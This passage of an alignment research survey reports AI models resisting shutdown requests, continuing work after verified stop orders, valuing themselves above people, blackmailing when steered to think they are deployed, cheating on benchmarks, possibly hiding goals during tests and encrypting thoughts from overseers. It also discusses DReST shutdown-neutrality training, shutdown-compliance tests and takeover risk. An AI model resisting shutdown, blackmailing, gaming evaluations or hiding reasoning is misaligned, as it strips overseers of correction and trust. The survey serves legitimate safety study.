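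They then fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice versions of the game. On 1,000 test prompts with larger coin values than in training, the ordinary model chose the long trajectory every time. The DReST model chose the best long option 436 times and the best short one 564 times, even though the long one was worth more.

The revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* used two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 2,048 training prompts from 40 families of tasks. Its most important test used 500 prompts with a kind of choice that the training didn't include. A model could make late shutdown more likely, which raised its expected score but lowered its score at each length, as in the 8.2 and 8.7 example. The table also includes an earlier test in which the 3-billion-parameter model could gain more time by influencing a human overseer.

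| Model | Rate of influencing shutdown, without DReST | With DReST | Prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice, without DReST | With DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (overseer test) | 91% | 47% | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

On these results, DReST would have almost eliminated the behaviour in a model that always took its most likely option. But deployed models usually sample from their options, and an agent with a 30% chance of influencing shutdown at each of five independent opportunities would have about an 83% chance of doing so at least once.

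A further check also showed that Qwen had mostly learned the intended rule. It favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score at every length, and was close to indifferent when this left its score unchanged. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so was better at every length, which suggests it had learned a cruder rule against choosing such options. Both models answered multiple-choice questions with stated scores and probabilities, so nobody yet knows whether the effect would hold in an agent working through a long task with tools.

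POST also doesn't solve the heavy machinery problem. A commenter defending the proposal under the researchers' post acknowledged that it guarantees nothing about other agents the model creates. The commenter argued that exact copies would also be neutral, and that changing a copy's preferences would take a training process that people could notice and that a neutral agent wouldn't spend resources to hide.

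### What neutrality costs

Thorstad thinks POST gives up too much performance. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that not paying tax leaves them better off whether or not they go to jail, and ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. If pressing a button gives an agent time to collect 100 coins instead of 1, a perfectly neutral agent presses it only half the time and collects about 50 on average. The loss grows without limit as the prize increases.

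Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness, unlike the everyday one, ignores the benefit of lasting longer. Thornley argues that an agent satisfying Neutrality+ can still be useful in the everyday sense, because it would act like an ordinary maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it stops. Cullen and colleagues haven't tested this. If few valuable tasks require an agent to prolong its own operation, a developer would lose little usefulness by using DReST, and it would be worth trying on larger models.

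### How current models respond to an order to stop

A developer can also test for shutdown resistance directly. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a shutdown request at one of ten points in recordings of agents at work and observed what a model did next. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using tasks from two benchmarks (fixing software bugs and working at a command line) and real conversations between developers and coding agents. The models could check a signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

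Overall, models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on software bugs, 3.6% of tests on command-line tasks and 1.4% of the real conversations. The table gives results from the command-line tasks. The last column shows how often a model stopped because of a fake request planted in a file or query result, which it should have ignored.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
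|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When a stop request is unsigned, a model that doesn't stop may just be cautious about who is asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks obedient when requests are unsigned, but it also obeyed most of the fake requests. The formal model that Soares and colleagues analysed doesn't include this difficulty, because its agent can always tell whether the shutdown button has been pressed.

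Some models carried on after confirming that a request was genuine, and in the real conversations, 61% of the failures to stop came after such a check. The stated reasons included unfinished work. Kimi K3 answered a warning about its token budget with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This resembles an agent that values finishing more than stopping, but the failures also include much milder cases. In 18.5% of the failures in real conversations, the model agreed to stop and gave no reason for delay, but chose the action for postponing. On software bugs, the models gave no explanation for about half the failures.

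These tests are probably more useful to a developer today than any of the theorems. External judges found the tests based on real conversations significantly harder to recognise as evaluations than those based on benchmarks. But Biyani and colleagues measured only what models did in tests, and a model that obeys small requests to stop might behave differently when it has more to lose.

### Whether models have coherent preferences

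Thornley's premises and most other results in agent foundations require an agent with stable preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have them. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then tried to assign each outcome a number so that the differences predicted the choices. They found that independently sampled preferences were largely consistent with each other, and more so in larger models. Some of the preferences were disturbing, with models valuing themselves above people. They concluded that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

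If they are right, both the premises and the conclusion that models will resist shutdown become more realistic as models grow. But there are good reasons to doubt that the measurement shows this much.

A question that allows only two answers can make preferences look complete when they are not. Someone who has no preference between a holiday and a pay rise still has to name one, and the fitted numbers will then show a complete ranking. An even split between two answers is also ambiguous, because the model might value the outcomes equally or have no preference between them. To tell these cases apart, a developer can improve one outcome slightly and ask again. If the model valued them equally, it should now choose the improved one. Cullen and colleagues' fine-tuned model stayed near an even split even though one option was worth more, so language models can at least be trained to have gaps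 in their preferences.

A model's answers to questions may also be poor evidence of how it behaves on tasks. It could answer consistently because its training text contains consistent opinions about which outcomes are worse. Whether a model stops when asked seems to depend heavily on the setting. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 0.9% of Biyani and colleagues' tests on software bugs and 11.7% of those on command-line tasks. In the real conversations, it failed in 18.2% of cases when the request was a plain "stop now". An agent with a single fixed preference between finishing and stopping could still vary like this if it valued some tasks more than others or doubted some requests more. But a developer would have to work out these differences before using a theorem about preferences to predict anything.

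A coherence test also covers only some of the theorems' assumptions. It doesn't show whether a model plans by working backwards from its later choices or is indifferent to tampering with the shutdown button. Some newer theory needs even stronger assumptions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models an AI that can defer to a person, block its own shutdown or shut itself down, and assumes that the AI's objective is to satisfy human preferences as well as possible. A developer who worries about hidden goals can't assume that objective.

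### Recovering what an agent knows

The premise of a theorem about world models is closer to something developers measure. A world model is an agent's internal knowledge of how its environment responds to actions. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have one, and that someone can extract it from the agent's choices alone.

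The extraction works by giving the agent choices between goals. Suppose pushing a door opens it 70% of the time, and the agent can choose between two goals for its next 100 pushes: that the door opens at most k times, or that it opens more than k times. A competent agent picks "more" when k is low and "at most" when k is high, switching when k is about 70. The switching point reveals the probability the agent has learned. A less competent agent might switch anywhere between 60 and 80, so its choices reveal the probability less precisely. Richens and colleagues show that better performance, or success at more complex goals, requires a more accurate world model.

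P here is competence across many goals, which capability tests partly measure. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and act partly at random, which brings it closer to real systems. The theorem could also help bound what a model can do. If a model's knowledge of some domain were provably too inaccurate, it couldn't reliably carry out long plans there, and a developer might accept this as one reason to release the model with fewer restrictions.

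The method takes the agent's goal as an input, so it can't reveal a hidden one. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives behaviour from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from behaviour and a world model, and their method derives a world model from behaviour and a goal. A model with a hidden goal might not pursue the goal it is given. If it underperformed on purpose, the extracted world model would be less accurate than the one the model actually has, and a developer relying on it would underestimate what the model could do.

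### Trust in a successor

More generally, an agent that builds or modifies another agent needs some reason to trust it, and ideally that trust would extend to every later generation. Researchers call agents that can trust their successors in this way "tiling agents." Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the problem in 2013 for agents that act only when they can prove that an action is safe.

If the original agent and its successor use the same mathematical axioms, the original can approve the successor only by proving that any action the successor proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, prevents this. If a consistent system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can already prove the statement. An agent that trusted its own system's proofs in general could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. It can safely trust a successor with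 weaker axioms, but then the axioms get weaker with each generation.

Later work found partial ways around the obstacle, for example by replacing proofs with probabilities. "Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an idealised reasoner that comes to trust its own future beliefs in a precise sense, but it needs far too much computation to run at a useful scale. The guarantee would be valuable to a developer who uses one model to help train the next. However, it assumes that the model chooses successors by this kind of reasoning, and nobody has shown that any trained network does.

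### The learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to prove guarantees for agents that learn about their surroundings. These are usually regret bounds, which limit how much worse the agent does than if it had known the environment from the start and followed the best policy. Ordinary Bayesian guarantees assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. This can't be true for an agent in the real world, because the world is far more complicated than anything the agent can represent.

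Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. A hypothesis in their theory can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, so it corresponds to a set of probability distributions. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected outcome over that set. For example, if an agent knows only that an even-money bet wins between 40% and 70% of the time, it evaluates the bet at 40% and turns it down.

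Kosoy wants to prove that an agent would work out what its user values and pursue that. So far, the proofs concern idealised learners in restricted settings. P would be that a training method satisfies the conditions of a regret bound. Because P is about the method, a developer wouldn't have to inspect the finished model. But nobody has proved that gradient descent on a large network meets such conditions, and the agenda would probably need a new kind of learning algorithm before a developer could use its guarantees.

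### The standard case

If a model passes its tests but shows signs of recognising that it is being tested, the developer can't use any theorem in the program to determine whether it has a hidden goal. Soares and colleagues do point out that an agent with unintended goals may behave well to avoid correction until it is powerful enough to resist.

The program could affect a choice to retrain. For the developer with a 2% prior, release is worth −1. If an unsafe model does its damage only by resisting shutdown, and DReST training halved that resistance, as it roughly did in the multiple-choice tests, the expected loss would fall from 2 to 1. Release would then be worth 0, before counting any loss of performance. A 90% cut in resistance would make release worth 0.8, so the size of the effect on large models matters a great deal.

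Neutrality is well defined when there are a few known trajectory lengths, and the requirements for the shutdown button are precise for simple idealised agents. "Corrigible" is much less well defined for a language model, and even "shutting down" is unclear if the model has left other programs running. Researchers have measured neutrality on small networks and on language models with up to 8 billion parameters, but not on frontier-size models. Biyani and colleagues tested frontier models for compliance, which doesn't depend on the theory. None of these experiments planted a strong preference for avoiding shutdown in a model and then checked whether DReST removed it or only taught the model to hide it, though that test looks feasible now. None of this work reports a developer using a theorem or DReST in a release decision. Many agent foundations researchers would reply that they are trying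 to clear up confusion about agents, not to assess today's models.

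## Whether a theory should be judged by the decisions it changes

If agent foundations researchers are trying to clear up confusion rather than assess today's models, their work may do poorly on the six questions mainly because the questions don't suit its aims. Supporters of the other programs could make similar complaints, so the test needs to be justified.

### The case for the test

The argument for judging a theory by the decisions it changes has three premises:

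1. Developers will make their most important decisions within a few years.
2. Few people work on alignment, so time spent on one question is time lost to another.
3. Researchers with no outside check on their progress tend to drift.

If these claims are right, researchers should prefer work that would change what a developer can do if it succeeded. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind defends a similar position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

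The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the next two to five because it thinks AI that matches people at most tasks could arrive by then. It would keep much of its approach even if such AI took 20 years to arrive, since it believes long projects consist of short steps and go faster with feedback.

The second premise is harder to check. The team claims only that the next person to join the field would do more good on practical problems than on reverse-engineering whole networks. It admits that it finds it hard to tell whether reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

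The third premise has the best evidence, which comes from the team's own mistakes. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations. The error fell, but nobody knew what a lower error was useful for. The team learned more when it used the autoencoders as probes and found that they did worse than simpler probes on unfamiliar data. It now looks for a "proxy task", a stand-in for the real goal that researchers can check today. It tries the simplest methods first and aims to drop an exploratory project after two weeks without promising results.

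This supports a weaker test than the six questions. A proxy task, such as finding a planted goal or predicting that a small change to a prompt will stop some behaviour, doesn't require a developer with a model to release. The team also warns that people can optimise a proxy too hard. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark of such lies but miss strategic deception. Changing a decision is also an imperfect proxy, because wrong results can change decisions as easily as right ones.

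The experiment closest to the standard case also began without a target. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards behaving as if it were in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often. Several steering directions removed stated suspicions of being tested from the model's output without causing any blackmail, so a team that had aimed only to remove those statements might have stopped too early. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result but not particularly helpful for finding one. Google DeepMind's team attributes his success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new frontier models, where there is a lot to find. Most theorists don't have that access.

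### Basic science

Nobody can list in advance what basic science will be good for. A critic commenting on the Google DeepMind post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, makes a related case for neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares less ambitious methods to debugging a program by adding print statements, where each run gives a little information and the accumulated picture can mislead. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which quickly reveals wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know about. He also expects understanding to last longer, because a developer who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working.

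Gao agrees that a field needs feedback, but thinks ambitious work already has it. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations and measure how much performance drops. They can also remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. A well-known 2022 circuit for one simple behaviour used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total. The newest circuits from Gao and his colleagues explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not quite fair, because the newer circuits come from models trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. On the strictest measures, all existing techniques still score zero.

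One commenter replied to Gao that full understanding is probably unattainable. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require accounting for the whole network, to show that no hidden structure invalidates the answer. The commenter still wants the work to continue because it may carry over better to very different future systems.

Nanda's team agrees that part of the field should do undirected research, though its members disagree about how much. Its main reply is that many researchers already prefer such work, and that recognizing a great idea is harder than persevering with one. The Newton example also leaves out everyone who followed their curiosity and found nothing. So the objection is a good reason not to make every researcher pass the test, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide about a model next month.

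### Clearing up confusion

Some defenders of agent foundations say that its purpose is to remove confusion about basic concepts, such as what a value is or what it means for an agent to accept correction. A developer won't notice this confusion when deciding whether to release a model, because it relies on whatever definitions its tests contain. To count how often GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work, OpenAI needed a definition of a misreport. If that definition had left out the kind of deception that matters most, the count would have been lower, and nothing in the release decision would have revealed the omission.

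One mathematician compares the subject to quantum mechanics. Physicists had to rely on mathematics because their intuitions failed at very small scales, and intuitions about today's chatbots may likewise fail for much more capable systems. Another defender says the theory focuses on ideal agents mainly because the mathematics for realistic ones doesn't exist yet.

A sceptic can reply that a clearer concept should eventually change what somebody measures. This has happened with the shutdown problem. Soares and colleagues published their requirements in 2015, Thornley's theorems and a training method followed in 2024, and by 2026 researchers could measure neutrality in models with 8 billion parameters. For nearly a decade, a strict test would have counted the 2015 work as a failure. But it took 11 years to get from a list of requirements to testing models with multiple-choice questions, and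 the first premise was that time is short. Even a writer who thinks most current alignment research misses the real problem compares the task to reaching the moon from ancient Greece, with agent foundations as the mathematics that eventually leads to calculus, which is essential but takes a very long time to arrive.

For conceptual work, the most useful of the six questions may be the first, whether two researchers with the same model would agree on what to compute. Researchers can make progress on it before anyone has a frontier model to apply the answer to.

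### Theory as insurance

Paul Christiano's case for ARC doesn't require its theory to help with any current model. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20–30% chance that, before AI is broadly superhuman, developers will no longer be able to use existing alignment and control methods to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over.

He thinks many of these methods would fail together. For example, if very capable models learned to game their training however developers set it up, every method that relies on adjusting the details of training would fail. Better detection might then alert developers to a problem they had no good way to respond to. A backup method would give them a way to respond. The value-of-information calculation omits this benefit because it takes the list of possible actions as given.

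Christiano wants to prepare the backup now because he expects any delay to last months or years, not decades. People would spend much of that time dealing with emergencies, and any conceptual research they got from AI systems might still be "slop".

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and says that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that working now significantly raises the chance of success. He also counts some smaller benefits. He doesn't write out the multiplication, so the table shows one set of inputs that gives his answer without the smaller benefits. Only the 10% and the 25%, the midpoint of his range, come from him, and the rest are illustrative.

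| Input | Value | A critic's value | Cut in risk with the critic's value (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods break down | 25% | 90% | 1.4 |
| AI takes over if they do | 50% | 25% | 0.2 |
| ARC reaches its goals in time | 10% | 1% | 0.04 |
| Share of that takeover risk removed by success | 80% | 20% | 0.1 |
| Share of ARC's chance that depends on working now | 40% | 5% | 0.05 |

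Multiplying the values in the second column gives 0.4 points. Each row of the last column changes one input and keeps the others.

One critic in the comments doubts that any current alignment technique could scale much further, since most amount to reinforcement learning in environments loosely associated with good behaviour. If the critic is right, a backup is more valuable. People who expect AI systems to do this research quickly later would lower the last input. The fourth input depends on whether understanding a network would let developers fix it. ARC would still have to turn its explanations into a better training objective, and Christiano says ARC hasn't spent much time on that recently.

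Christiano names one of the main arguments against working on ARC. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle, but that AI takes over anyway because developers apply them badly. With the inputs above, 12.5 of the 20 points of risk come from cases where the methods break down and 7.5 from cases where they would have worked. A project that cut those 7.5 points by a little over 5% would therefore do as much good as ARC. Whether ARC is worth its researchers' time depends on how hard that cut would be to achieve, and he thinks few other projects can compete.

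Supporters of almost any theory could claim that it has a small chance of preventing a disaster, so the strength of the insurance argument depends on its numbers. The argument is stronger for ARC than for most programs because Christiano has given his numbers and thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within a year if the bet has failed.

In *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, a critic turns the insurance argument against practical work, arguing that ambitious interpretability might one day guarantee that an AI reports its beliefs honestly, while practical work may only strengthen the methods developers already have. A defender of practical work, commenting on the Google DeepMind post, answers that measures such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps no one could be sure of that beforehand.

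### Problems that AI systems could finish

If AI systems can soon solve any problem with a clear measure of success, stating a problem precisely is valuable even if nobody can solve it yet. The conjecture about natural latents, which Lorell eventually proved with the help of language models, fits this pattern.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested something similar for ten faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train a small open-weight model with it for about 30 minutes, and see the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and the researchers kept one more benchmark secret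 from them. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's scores on mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, depending on the fault. The leading methods also improved on the original model's score on the secret benchmark for all ten faults, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

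For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human researchers' methods closed an average of 20%. Anthropic says the agents' best method beat the best human method by only 20%. Neither comparison is like for like, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score is the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

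Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference in 30 runs, compared with 30 runs in which they chose their own direction. This suggests that people contributed mainly by choosing what to measure. The choice mattered because agents that optimised a single benchmark found methods that didn't generalise. Anthropic had drawn a similar lesson from the study it announced in April in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), concluding that designing evaluations was replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck.

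Neither study shows that AI systems could finish a theory whose aims are still vague. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets errors through. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and the researchers could spot this because they had fixed rules and complete records. A persuasive but mistaken argument about what corrigibility means would be harder to catch.

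ARC's plans have the same limit. Its researchers already rely heavily on AI assistance, and it is hiring someone to build better tools and automate the work as fast as possible. Automation suits part of its problem, because anyone can measure an estimate's error and how much computation it took. But the score in ARC's estimation contest couldn't capture whether an estimate was "mechanistic", and the best methods in the first phase were mostly variations on sampling, the approach ARC hopes to replace. Agents optimising the same score would probably have produced similar methods faster. They would have even less guidance on anomaly detection, because ARC hasn't stated that problem precisely.

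Theory could also give automated researchers a target. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents can do nothing about a failure too rare to have a benchmark, and suggest developing accurate estimates of very low probabilities for agents to optimise. ARC is trying to produce something close to this. The estimates would have to stay accurate under that optimisation, though, since agents might find methods that lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

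This objection most strongly supports programs that have stated their problems precisely. It also suggests that theorists should spend more time on definitions and conjectures and less on proofs that a machine may soon find.

### Theory that doesn't assess a model

Developers can also use theory to choose a training method. The best real example is still OpenAI's rule that keeps the chain of thought from automated graders. Research on a training method also shaped a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Other researchers had found that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains flattery or a jailbreak, can reinforce bad tendencies the model already has. Chen and colleagues therefore had Sonnet 5 work on all ten faults at once, and rejected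 any method that made one of them significantly worse. After 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. The finding about consistency training is empirical, but a theorem about a training method could affect a developer's choices in the same way.

Theory can also set the conditions for a pause. Anthropic's original scaling policy said that the safeguards for a later level of capability might require methods that didn't exist yet, such as using interpretability to show from a model's mechanisms that it was unlikely to behave catastrophically. Under a policy like that, a company would have to wait until researchers developed the methods. Anthropic has since withdrawn its commitment to pause, so this condition hasn't delayed a model. It would also have been hard to apply, because someone has to be able to tell when it is met. OpenAI could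 end its September pause after 11 days because its engineers could check that they had repaired particular flaws. A condition such as "show that the model has no hidden goal" can't start or end a pause until someone defines what would satisfy it. Supplying that definition would be a contribution even if no current model could meet it.

A theorist might also prove that some kind of assurance is impossible. Suppose an unsafe model gives exactly the same outputs as a safe one on every input that looks like a test. Every recognisable test then gives the same result for both models, however the developer scores it. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so running any number of these tests can't change the probability that the model is unsafe. A developer in the standard case who took this possibility seriously would stop adding such tests and look for ones the model can't recognise, or for evidence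 from its internals.

A stronger result, proving that training could hide a dangerous behaviour from every efficient analysis at frontier scale, would make a clean audit of the finished weights much weaker evidence of safety. It would also give developers a strong reason to record how structure forms during training, as ARC already proposes. One commenter on Gao's post worries that an AI might encrypt its thoughts and leave overseers nothing to read. Cryptographers have proved that no method can scramble every program so well that its code reveals nothing beyond its outputs. They widely believe that a weaker kind of scrambling is possible, after which nobody could efficiently tell apart two programs of equal size that always give the same outputs. None of this shows that ordinary training scrambles a network.
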